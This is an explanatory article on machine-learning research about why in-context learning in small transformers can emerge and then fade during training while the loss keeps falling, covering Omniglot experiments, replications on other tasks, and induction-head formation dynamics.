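# Why in-context learning can appear and fade during training, and why the training loss does not show it

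## In-context learning, in-weights learning and the training loss

In-context learning (ICL) is the use of examples or patterns in the input to solve a task without changing the network's weights, the numbers set by training. For example, a large language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth into French, although nobody trained it on that particular exercise. In controlled experiments on transformers, the standard type of network for language models, ICL has appeared partway through training and then faded as training continued. The training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, kept falling throughout.

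That looks like a paradox if one reads the loss as a measure of everything a network can do. It measures something much narrower.

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your".

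During training, a language model predicts the next token of a real text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, and an algorithm called gradient descent changes the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. This process repeats token by token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Once training stops and people start using the model, the weights no longer change. In-context learning happens during this second phase, called inference.

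The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Averaged over T predictions, this is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here w₁ to wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the token that actually follows. If the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.01 at 0.99, and 6.9 at 0.001.

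Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, with one term for every token in the vocabulary. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, all but one of those terms are zero in language modelling, because the true distribution puts probability 1 on the token that came next and 0 on every other token. The loss therefore depends only on the probability the network gave the correct token, not on how the network arrived at it. If one network finds that token in the context and another has it stored in its weights, and both give it a probability of 0.9, their losses are identical.

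Papers on language models often quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. A loss of 1.39 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 4, the value for a model that always spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, one of them correct. Textbooks usually define perplexity as the nth root of the inverse probability of a text, where n is the number of tokens and the root corrects for length. The two definitions agree because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Perplexity is therefore the average loss on another scale and can't reveal anything the average loss doesn't. It also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing perplexity between models with very different tokenizers means little.

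### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, or blocks, usually from 12 to 96 or more, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. After the last block, a matrix turns each vector into a list of scores, and a function called softmax turns those scores into the prediction, a set of probabilities that add up to 1.

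Each token position has its own running vector, which passes from block to block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this the residual stream. Every component of every block reads from the vector and adds its result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier components have added. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but all the layers pass information through it. Its width is limited, and a typical MLP block alone has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different computations in the same network therefore have to share the space.

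Each block has two main parts, and the first of them is a set of attention heads working in parallel. A head computes three vectors from each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

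where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors. A large weight αᵢⱼ means that the head copies a lot of information from position j to position i. Attention is the only place in a transformer where information moves from one position to another, so anything the network does with examples in its context has to pass through attention heads. One kind matters especially for ICL: the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it.

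The second part is the feedforward or MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. It is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position, so it can only transform what is already in the stream at that position. Several lines of research suggest that MLP blocks hold much of a model's stored knowledge, such as which surname tends to follow which first name. The split between attention for context and MLPs for memory is only a rough guide, because attention heads also have weights that are set by training.

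The networks in the experiments on fading ICL are far smaller than commercial language models. A typical one has 12 layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. GPT-3, the model that made ICL famous, has 96 layers and a residual stream 12,288 numbers wide.

### One character, two ways to name it

In-weights learning (IWL), the opposite of learning from the context, means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights, regardless of the context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, set up a task that makes the contrast easy to see. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Every training sequence shows the network eight images, each followed by its label, a number. The network must then predict the label of a ninth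 image, the query. The loss formula is the one above, applied only to this final prediction.

Suppose the Greek letter theta has the label 17 in every training sequence. A sequence might contain three drawings of theta, each followed by 17, among five images of other characters, and then a new drawing of theta as the query. The model can find the images in the context that match the query and copy the number after them, which is ICL, or it can ignore the context and use a link between theta and 17 stored in its weights, which is IWL. Both methods give 17, and the training loss is the same for both whenever they give 17 the same probability.

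To separate the two kinds of learning, the experimenters reassign the labels. The context now holds four thetas labelled 0 and four lambdas labelled 1, and the query is another theta. Copying from the context gives 0, the correct answer, while the link stored in the weights still gives 17. Chan and colleagues compared only the network's outputs for 0 and 1, so a network with only stored links could do no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They usually used characters that the network had never seen in training, for which it could have no stored label. Familiar characters gave much the same results.

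The reverse test keeps every label as it was in training but removes theta from the context. The network can't copy the answer, so it must have stored the link between theta and 17 to answer correctly. Guessing succeeds about once in 1,600 tries. An evaluator is a set of test sequences designed so that only one strategy can answer them. Most of the evidence on the rise and fall of ICL consists of scores on these two evaluators.

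Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (a different Chan), wrote the distinction down as a formula. Their in-weight predictor g depends only on the query x. Their in-context predictor h outputs a weighted average of the labels in the context, plus a tiny probability ε for every possible label so that the loss stays finite. The whole model mixes the two:

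$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\, g(x) + \bigl(1 - \alpha(\tilde{x})\bigr)\, h(\tilde{x})$$

where x̃ is the full sequence, context and query together, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from sequence to sequence. If theta is missing from the context and no other item there carries the label 17, then h gives the right answer only the probability ε, at a cost of ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.001 that comes to 6.9 nats. If the labels have been reassigned, the in-weight predictor g is the one that pays.

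In real networks, ICL and in-weights learning overlap. The ability to do ICL is itself learned in training and stored in the weights, and a network can also combine information from the context with information from the weights. In some of the experiments, a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) displaces ICL. It uses stored associations to choose among the labels present in the context.

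Researchers can run the same test on ordinary text by showing a language model film reviews with the labels swapped, so that positive reviews carry the label "negative", and checking whether it follows the swap. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes this from giving the examples random labels and still expecting the usual answers, because only swapped labels require the model to infer a new relationship from the context. Examples with wrong answers can still raise a model's score, apparently by showing it the task and the format, so a good few-shot score is weak evidence of ICL in the strict sense.

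Whether a model can learn swapped labels evidently depends on the task as well as the model's size. According to earlier work reviewed in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models about the size of GPT-3 can eventually learn them, but smaller ones cannot. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, all the models, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned swapped labels to some degree on tasks about understanding a given text.

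### GPT-3 and the assumption of persistence

Networks that learned from examples in their input existed well before large language models, but their designers had trained them to do so. The designers reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, so links between inputs and labels stored in the weights were useless and the network had to rely on the context. Language models acquired the ability without being trained this way. Researchers noticed signs of it in GPT-2 in 2019, and it drew wide attention a year later, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3.

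GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was trained only to predict the next token. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples in the input, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100, without updating its weights. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with several. They also trained smaller models, starting at 125 million parameters, and found that larger models often benefited more from examples. They left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples or recognising tasks from its training data.

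Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term has had two meanings ever since. Brown and colleagues meant performance on specific tasks with examples in the input. Other researchers mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more context. Olsson and colleagues measured this second kind of ICL as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. A model can do well on this measure and still fail to follow a reassigned label.

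Brown and colleagues also noted that the loss falls smoothly as models grow and correlates with performance on many tasks. They hoped, as many others did, that ICL might therefore improve as the loss fell. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) described a related belief about single training runs that had mostly gone unstated. They called it persistence, the belief that once a model has trained long enough for an ability that depends on ICL to appear, the ability stays as long as the training loss keeps falling.

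Training can remove in-context learning (ICL) while the loss keeps falling, because ICL helps lower the loss only while nothing else in the network predicts the training data equally well. It is natural to assume otherwise, since ICL presumably appeared because it lowered the loss, and further training that lowers the loss would seem likely to preserve it. The assumption also has financial consequences. Large models are expensive to run, so developers often overtrain a small one, which means training it on more data than would minimise the loss for the computing power used. This makes sense if longer training only adds abilities, but Singh and colleagues found cases where it removed ICL.

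### Three places to measure

Training loss is measured on the sequences that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. Held-out loss is measured on sequences of the same kind that the network has not trained on, such as new drawings of theta with the usual label in the context. Comparing the two shows whether a network has merely memorised its training sequences. Test perplexity for language models is usually a held-out measurement. Held-out loss does not distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning, because held-out sequences follow the same rules as the training data and both strategies solve them.

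Only data of another kind can tell the strategies apart. Such a test is out-of-distribution: the process that generated the training data would never, or hardly ever, produce these sequences. In the theta example:

| Sequence | Copying from the context | Using the stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Training: thetas labelled 17 in the context | Right | Right |
| Held-out: new drawings, same labels | Right | Right, if the link extends to new drawings |
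| Labels reassigned to 0 and 1 | Right | No better than chance |
| Usual labels, no theta in the context | No better than chance | Right |

Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on the training data as well as the test. In the main experiment of Singh and colleagues, every training context contained examples of the query's class, so the network never saw sequences without a match during training. Its accuracy on such sequences rose very slowly, even though it answered the training sequences perfectly. When some of the training sequences also lacked a match, accuracy on the same test was far higher. A low test score can therefore mean either that the network has not stored the association or that it has stored it in a form that fails on unfamiliar sequences.

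Training loss is linked to ability when the test data resemble the training data. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude that pretraining loss predicts later abilities but that the connection can break down completely when the data shift. For example, suppose two networks both give theta's usual label, 17, a probability of 0.98 on training sequences, one by copying it from the context and the other from its weights. Each has a loss of 0.02 nats. On a sequence where theta has the label 0 instead, the copying network still has a loss of 0.02. If the other network keeps 0.98 on label 17 and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over 1,599 other labels, its loss is 11.3. Sequences with reassigned labels never occur in the training data, so this difference does not affect the average training loss.

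## The experiments in which in-context learning appeared and then faded

The evidence that in-context learning (ICL) can fade goes back to an experiment that Singh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They took most of its design from a 2022 experiment, and the main change was that they trained for up to a hundred times as long.

The 2022 experiment had a different purpose. Stephanie Chan and colleagues wanted to know why language models learn from context at all.

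### Training data that favours learning from context

They suspected the data was the cause. Natural text is bursty, meaning that its words come in clusters. For example, an article about a volcano uses the word "volcano" a dozen times, while most other articles never use it. Natural text also has a few very common words and many rare ones, and the meaning of a word often depends on the text around it. The team built these properties into sequences of Omniglot characters, one at a time, and measured how much ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) resulted.

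The bursty sequences had three drawings of the query's character in the context, three of a second character and two of other characters. The second character also appeared three times so that a network couldn't get the right answer by naming the most frequent label. In the non-bursty sequences, all eight context characters were random, so the query's character was almost never among them. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the networks did at in-context learning and the worse they did at in-weights learning.

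The number of characters mattered too. With 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 strengthened ICL and weakened IWL, and increasing it to 12,800, by rotating and mirroring the originals, continued both trends. The network with 1,600 characters had memorised far less even after the same number of exposures per character, so the fact that each character comes up less often when there are more of them does not fully explain the effect.

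More surprisingly, ICL tended to be stronger when the images of each character varied more, although this variety makes it harder to recognise that two images show the same character. Variety evidently hindered memorising even more than it hindered recognition. Giving each character several possible labels, with only one used in any given sequence, also favoured ICL.

In most of these runs a network ended up with one ability or the other. The exception came from making some characters much more common than others, according to a Zipf distribution:

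$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

Here x is a character's rank in order of frequency. All characters are equally common when α = 0. When α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the third one-third as often. At this value, the same network memorised the ten most common characters and also learned from context. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never showed ICL on data that produced it in transformers.

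All these runs stopped at 500,000 training steps, where a step is one update of the weights. By then, ICL had already declined from its peak in some settings, though it showed no sign of declining in the burstiest one. Chan and colleagues wrote that networks that start out favouring ICL can often move towards IWL "with enough repetition".

### The same training for fifty million steps

Singh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, trained for longer in that most favourable setting. Their standard network had the usual 12 layers and width of 64, with eight attention heads per layer. It trained on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. Every training sequence was bursty, and every character kept the same label throughout. Each step used 32 sequences. Most runs lasted up to 50 million steps, though the team stopped some early once the decline was clear. They ran each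 setting with two seeds, which gave the runs different random starting weights.

More than 10²⁷ different training sequences are possible with these characters, so the network practically never received the same one twice and could not memorise whole sequences. It could memorise individual characters, however, since at 32 sequences per step each character had served as the query about 10,000 times by step 500,000 and about a million times by step 50 million.

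The sequences below follow the examples in the paper's appendix, with Greek letters standing for drawings. Theta's usual label is again 17, and lambda's is 24.

| Sequence | Context | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | θ 17, λ 24, θ 17, θ 17, α 0, λ 24, β 1, λ 24 | θ | 17, by either strategy |
| ICL evaluator | θ 0, θ 0, λ 1, θ 0, λ 1, λ 1, θ 0, λ 1 | θ | 0, from the context |
| IWL evaluator | α 0, γ 2, ζ 5, β 1, λ 24, δ 3, η 7, κ 9 | θ | 17, from the weights |
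| Flipped labels | θ 24, θ 24, λ 17, θ 24, λ 17, λ 17, θ 24, λ 17 | θ | 24 from the context, 17 from the weights |
| Copy available | α 0, γ 2, ζ 5, β 17, λ 24, δ 3, η 7, κ 9 | θ | 17, with the label present but attached to the wrong character |

Accuracy on the ICL evaluator climbed well above chance. It peaked only after step 500,000, where the 2022 runs had ended, and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose slowly over the whole run, and the training loss kept falling.

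The loss could keep falling even though the network already answered every training sequence correctly, because accuracy measures only whether the right label has the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, accuracy stays the same while the loss drops from 0.01 nats to 0.001. Anyone watching only the loss curve would have seen steady improvement.

The fading of ICL in the 2023 runs is surprising because ICL was sufficient for the entire training task. Every context contained the answer three times, so a network that only matched and copied could have answered every training sequence correctly. In the 2022 runs with some non-bursty sequences, a network that relied on the context alone would have failed on those sequences, which explains why training eventually built up stored associations.

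Singh and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they did not test, about why in-context learning fades. Attention uses a softmax, which always leaves some weight on the wrong items, so a network that copies from the context may never be quite as confident as one that has stored the answer. Even tiny gains in confidence lower the cross-entropy loss.

They tried the two stricter evaluators in the table in shorter runs, where a separate, pretrained network had turned the images into vectors. With flipped labels, the networks trained on 1,600 characters never got above 50 per cent, so they usually gave the stored label rather than the one in the context. With 12,800 characters, accuracy rose above 50 per cent and then fell, while performance on the standard ICL evaluator still looked stable. Developers who rely on an easy test could therefore be late to notice that ICL is fading.

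The networks also did better on the copy-available sequences than on the ordinary IWL evaluator, so having the right label in the context helped even though nothing there connected it to the query. This was an early hint of context-constrained in-weights learning, the hybrid strategy that *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) later identified.

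### What raises the peak and what slows the decline

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data to see whether the decline would go away. Making the network deeper did not stop the decline, which was about equally steep at every depth. There was no consistent trend with depth, and in-context learning peaked lower in the 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one.

The data had clearer effects. Increasing the number of drawings per character from 10 to 15 to 20 raised the peak but made the decline steeper. Adding characters also raised the peak, but made the decline gentler. To compare the two ways of enlarging a data set, the team built two sets of 256,000 image-label pairs, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. The set with more characters gave the higher peak and the slower decline. At 160 drawings per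 character, the extra variety had become harmful to ICL.

The decline is probably slower because, as the paper suggests, each character comes up less often when there are more of them. In the set with 12,800 characters, each one is the query an eighth as often, so the network needs more steps to memorise it. But extra characters only delay the decline, since ICL still faded with 12,800 of them.

With a Zipf distribution of exponent 1, ICL still rose and then declined, but it peaked much later than with equally common characters, and the decline was gentle. The network also stored more associations during training, so stopping at the right moment would produce a network that could both learn in context and recall stored associations. At an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared. The most common character alone then makes up about 61 per cent of draws, so a network can do well by memorising a few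 labels.

Natural language has a large vocabulary and an exponent near 1, and the team thought this might be why nobody had reported fading ICL in language models. To get a little closer to language models, they replaced the drawings with token embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's vocabulary, from the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model. They sorted the vectors by similarity into 3,200 groups of five, and each group replaced a character. One group contained the tokens for "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne".

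Two groupings for each of the four models gave eight data sets, and ICL faded on all eight. The peaks were lower than with Omniglot, and ICL rose and fell faster, as one would expect since each data set had half as many token-label pairs as Omniglot had image-label pairs. The outcome depended more on the starting weights than before, and with one seed ICL never emerged. The link to language is weak because, although the vectors come from a language model, the sequences are still a matching exercise and contain no sentences.

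Of everything the team tried, only a penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline altogether.

### Width, and the case for competition

In wider networks, ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually. Singh and colleagues noted that if the circuits for ICL and IWL compete for space in the residual stream, a wider stream should let them coexist for longer.

The team also tested a simpler explanation, that wide networks are just better at ICL, by training networks of different widths on two further kinds of data. One contained only sequences like those in the ICL evaluator and the other only sequences like those in the IWL evaluator, so just one strategy could work on each. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL.

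That counts against the simpler explanation and makes the main result harder to explain without competition, since a network that is better at memorising should, if anything, lose ICL sooner. The argument is still indirect, because it shows that ICL lasts longer where there is more space, but not which parts of the network are competing or what they are competing for.

### Replications in Omniglot and in other tasks

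The evidence in 2023 was narrow. The standard network had the same width and depth as the transformer in the 2022 version of the experiment, which had 831,479 parameters, about 200,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The data were artificial, and each setting was run with only two seeds, even though the starting weights can determine whether ICL emerges at all. Later work has largely resolved the concern about seeds and has extended the finding to other tasks, but still with small networks and artificial data.

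The closest replication is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the 2023 paper. The experiment again used the Omniglot task, with fixed labels and only bursty sequences, and ran for 40 million training steps with four seeds. ICL again rose early and then gradually declined as IWL improved.

They mainly studied networks that reuse layers. A looped network passes its input through the same four layers three times. A grown network starts with four layers and reaches twelve by copying layers during training, after which each copy's weights change independently. Both retained more ICL than an ordinary 12-layer network but did worse at IWL. The grown network's results ended up close to those of the ordinary four-layer network it started from, which suggests that the shallow network retained ICL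 better than the deep one. The 2023 experiments showed no such pattern, so the effect of depth remains unsettled.

Kapl and colleagues also trained networks on sequences with the labels reassigned every time. Across eight seeds, all four designs reached close to 100 per cent accuracy within a million steps. So the 12-layer network could learn from context when there was no other way to solve the task.

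Modular arithmetic gives a quite different test. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, used rules of the form

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means keeping the remainder after division by 29. If a is 2 and b is 3, the inputs 10 and 5 give 35, and the answer is 6. There are 841 such rules. The network received a series of worked examples without being told a and b, and had to predict each answer. To test ICL, the team used rules that had not occurred in training.

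With 256 training rules, a six-layer network first got better at unseen rules and then got worse within 200,000 steps, on average over three seeds. Networks with two or four layers didn't show this rise and fall. The four-layer network could still handle unseen rules at the end of training, while the two-layer network failed to learn them from so few training rules. He and colleagues attribute the six-layer network's decline to its greater capacity, which left it room to memorise.

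Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning also appeared and then faded in a transformer trained on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two-layer transformer was trained to predict every next state in sequences of 512 states, each sequence generated by one of 128 chains. After about 600 training steps, its error dropped sharply on both the training chains and new ones. The error on the new chains then began to rise, while the error on the training chains did not.

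*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports a similar result for linear regression, where each context follows a linear formula with hidden coefficients. A network with few training tasks first improved on new tasks and then overfitted to its training tasks. Removing memorised information from its weights closed roughly half the gap to its best earlier performance on new tasks, so at least part of the lost ability must still have been in the network.

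*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) adds a fifth kind of task, in which the inputs are points on a sphere and each task has its own set of five reference points. Each input takes the label of the nearest reference point. With two sets of reference points in the training data, a small transformer memorised them straight away. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it lasted much better. Two of the three authors had worked on the 2023 paper, so this confirmation is less independent than the others.

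The Markov and regression results are also less puzzling than the Omniglot one. A network that has memorised the 128 training chains only has to identify which one produced the current sequence. Park and colleagues point out that this generally predicts the training data better than estimating every transition probability from scratch. Memorising therefore lowers the training loss further than ICL alone can. In the Omniglot task, the network can answer every training sequence correctly with either strategy, so any advantage in loss must come from small differences in confidence.

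### Cases where it lasted or never appeared

In-context learning (ICL) doesn't always fade, even when both strategies solve the whole task. Bryan Chan and colleagues, who proposed the formula that mixes an in-weight and an in-context predictor, trained networks for millions of steps on data where the context always contained the answer. On Omniglot, with two image-label pairs in each context, ICL weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared completely. On a synthetic task with a single pair in the context, it didn't fade at all.

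The synthetic task makes ICL unusually easy. The context holds only one label, which is always correct, so the network can copy it without searching. Chan and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how hard each strategy is for the task. The case they call their most surprising doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In an Omniglot experiment with very noisy images, the transformer lost its ICL as the training set grew, even though a network restricted to memorising never became more accurate than one trained to use the context.

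Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also found that easier matching helped, in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*. They trained a GPT-2-type network on Omniglot, with 90 per cent of the sequences bursty, and saw ICL emerge and then decline. When they put exact copies of the query image in the context, instead of other drawings of the same character, ICL became stronger and faded less, and one copy was enough for it to emerge.

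They then tried more complex images from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD, a set of textures. Bursty sequences alone produced no ICL on these images, but exact copies produced it on all three datasets. The recipe from 2022 therefore depends on images as simple as handwritten characters, at least for networks of this kind.

The result with exact copies is consistent with the finding that more varied images favour ICL, because the copies remove variety only within a sequence. Images with the same label still differ from one sequence to the next, so memorising stays as hard as before, while finding the match becomes trivial.

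## How the circuit for in-context learning forms, and why it forms suddenly

To answer an Omniglot sequence from the context, a model must match the query to a drawing and copy the label one position to the drawing's right. Because the label is in the next position, the usual solution takes two attention heads in different layers, and neither helps much without the other. Most explanations of why in-context learning (ICL) appears suddenly start from this dependence.

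### Two heads and a buffer

After the sequence θ, 17, λ, 24, θ, the network should predict 17. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the item there into the current position. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) calls the destination a buffer, a part of the residual stream separate from the part that holds the current position's own item.

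| Position | Item | Buffer | Does the buffer match θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ | empty | No |
| 2 | 17 | θ | Yes |
| 3 | λ | 17 | No |
| 4 | 24 | λ | No |
| 5 | θ (query) | 24 | No |

In a later layer, the induction head compares the query, θ, with the buffers. Position 2 matches, so the head attends there and copies 17 to the last position, which raises the score of 17 in the output. If θ had occurred several times, followed by different labels, the head would average over those labels, which estimates how often each one follows θ.

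The procedure is the same for any pair of items, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so a network with an induction head can follow reassigned labels.

The induction head depends almost entirely on the buffer. In a language model studied in *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. Olsson and colleagues instead changed the architecture so that each position's key could include part of the key before it, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise hardly learn from context, then acquired ICL, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

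### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by showing models a random string of tokens twice and checking which heads could find the current token's earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. They tracked these heads in 34 transformers during training, along with each model's in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th.

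Early in training, the gain from the extra context was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it grew to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training, in both small and large models. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability late in the context as near its start. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads and gained little from the extra context.

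The training loss showed this change as a small bump, where it fell faster for a while. Text repeats itself so often that better copying affects a large share of all predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then.

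In small models without MLP blocks, induction heads explain nearly all of ICL, since removing them during testing removed almost all of the gain. For large models, Olsson and colleagues showed only that the heads and ICL appeared at the same time, sometimes using just 15 checkpoints per run. They point out that the window could instead mark the moment when layers first learn to work together, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. Later work by Yin and Steinhardt, cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), attributes learning tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads. The case for induction heads is therefore strongest for copying and matching, which the Omniglot task requires.

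### Steps that only pay off in order

The timing alone doesn't explain the suddenness. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so one might expect the circuit to improve gradually.

Reddy examined the process in a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. The task simplified the Omniglot one by replacing the drawings with random points scattered around class centres. Each context had eight labelled items, with 32 possible labels. To make ICL form quickly, Reddy included many sequences with new classes and random labels.

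Accuracy first rose slowly from 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8, as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the context but not to identify the correct one. Accuracy then jumped to 100 per cent, and the attention patterns of the previous-token head and the induction head appeared at the same time.

A model of the loss with only three parameters reproduces this course. Let δ be the strength of attention to the previous item, β the strength of matching against the buffer, and ξ how well the output layer has learned to recognise labels. With N labels in the context and M labels in total, the loss is

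$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (M-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,\xi, \qquad y = \beta\,\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+N}$$

Here z is the correct label's lead over the wrong labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the labels not in the context. All three parameters start at zero, so both leads are zero and the loss is ln M, the loss from guessing uniformly among all M labels.

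At that point, changing β or δ does nothing, because ξ multiplies everything. Increasing ξ lowers the loss immediately, because it rules out labels that are missing from the context. Once ξ has grown, increasing β also lowers the loss, and once β has grown, increasing δ does too.

The formula also shows why the end comes quickly. With eight labels in the context, the share of attention that goes to the correct label is as follows:

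| | δ = 0 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| β = 2 | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| β = 6 | 11% | 53% | 92% |

Previous-item attention has no effect without matching, and even strong matching has little effect without previous-item attention. When both are moderately strong, strengthening either one further has a large effect, because one softmax feeds into another. A plot of the loss against the parameters therefore shows a plateau followed by a steep drop.

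Reddy tested the role of the slow phase by removing it. When there are only eight labels and every context contains all of them, picking a random label from the context is no better than guessing. The network then learned to use the context properly in only two of six seeds, and in the other four it settled slowly into a worse solution. Learning to pick labels from the context first evidently helps the network find the full solution.

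ICL did not fade in these simulations. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise their training data, which these small networks did not do after the induction head had brought the loss close to zero.

### Two weak slopes and a cliff

Reddy's three-parameter loss leaves out randomness in the data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) derives the plateau from the statistics of the training sequences. It uses the same kind of Markov-chain task as Park and colleagues, with ten states. For this part of the theory, every sequence comes from a new chain, so there is nothing to memorise.

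A transformer first learns to predict each state in proportion to how often it has occurred in the sequence so far. The loss then stays for a long time near the level this strategy gives. It drops abruptly when the network starts to count only the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as an induction head does.

To find out what happens on the plateau, Gibson and colleagues removed the MLP blocks and used the fact that the names of the states are interchangeable. This left few parameters, and training mainly moved two of them. They are again the attention to the previous state, δ, and the strength of matching, β:

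$$\alpha^{(1)}_{ij} \propto e^{\delta\,[\,j=i-1\,]}, \qquad \alpha^{(2)}_{ij} \propto e^{\beta\, m_{ij}}, \qquad m_{ij} = \sum_{k\le j} \alpha^{(1)}_{jk}\,[\,s_k = s_i\,]$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity mᵢⱼ is the share of the buffer at position j that consists of the current state sᵢ. When δ is large, each buffer holds only the previous state. When β is also large, the second layer attends only to positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current state.

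Both parameters start at zero, where both layers simply average over the context. In a rough calculation that replaces sums over a sequence with their expected values, the loss near this point changes only with the product βδ. The slope of the loss with respect to each parameter is therefore zero while the other parameter is zero, so training should stall. The calculation also doesn't determine which direction training will take, because βδ is also positive when both parameters are negative, and that direction does not lead to an induction head.

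Sequences are finite, however, and a more careful calculation finds a small slope for each parameter:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta,\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta, \qquad c_\beta \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad c_\delta \approx \frac{F}{3N}$$

N is the context length, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N. I and F are positive numbers that depend on the kind of chain.

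The slope for δ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. If the last two states are A and B, A is slightly more likely to come next than its overall frequency suggests, so some extra attention to the previous state helps prediction. With ten states, F is about 0.08, and in a context of 256 states the slope is only about 0.0001.

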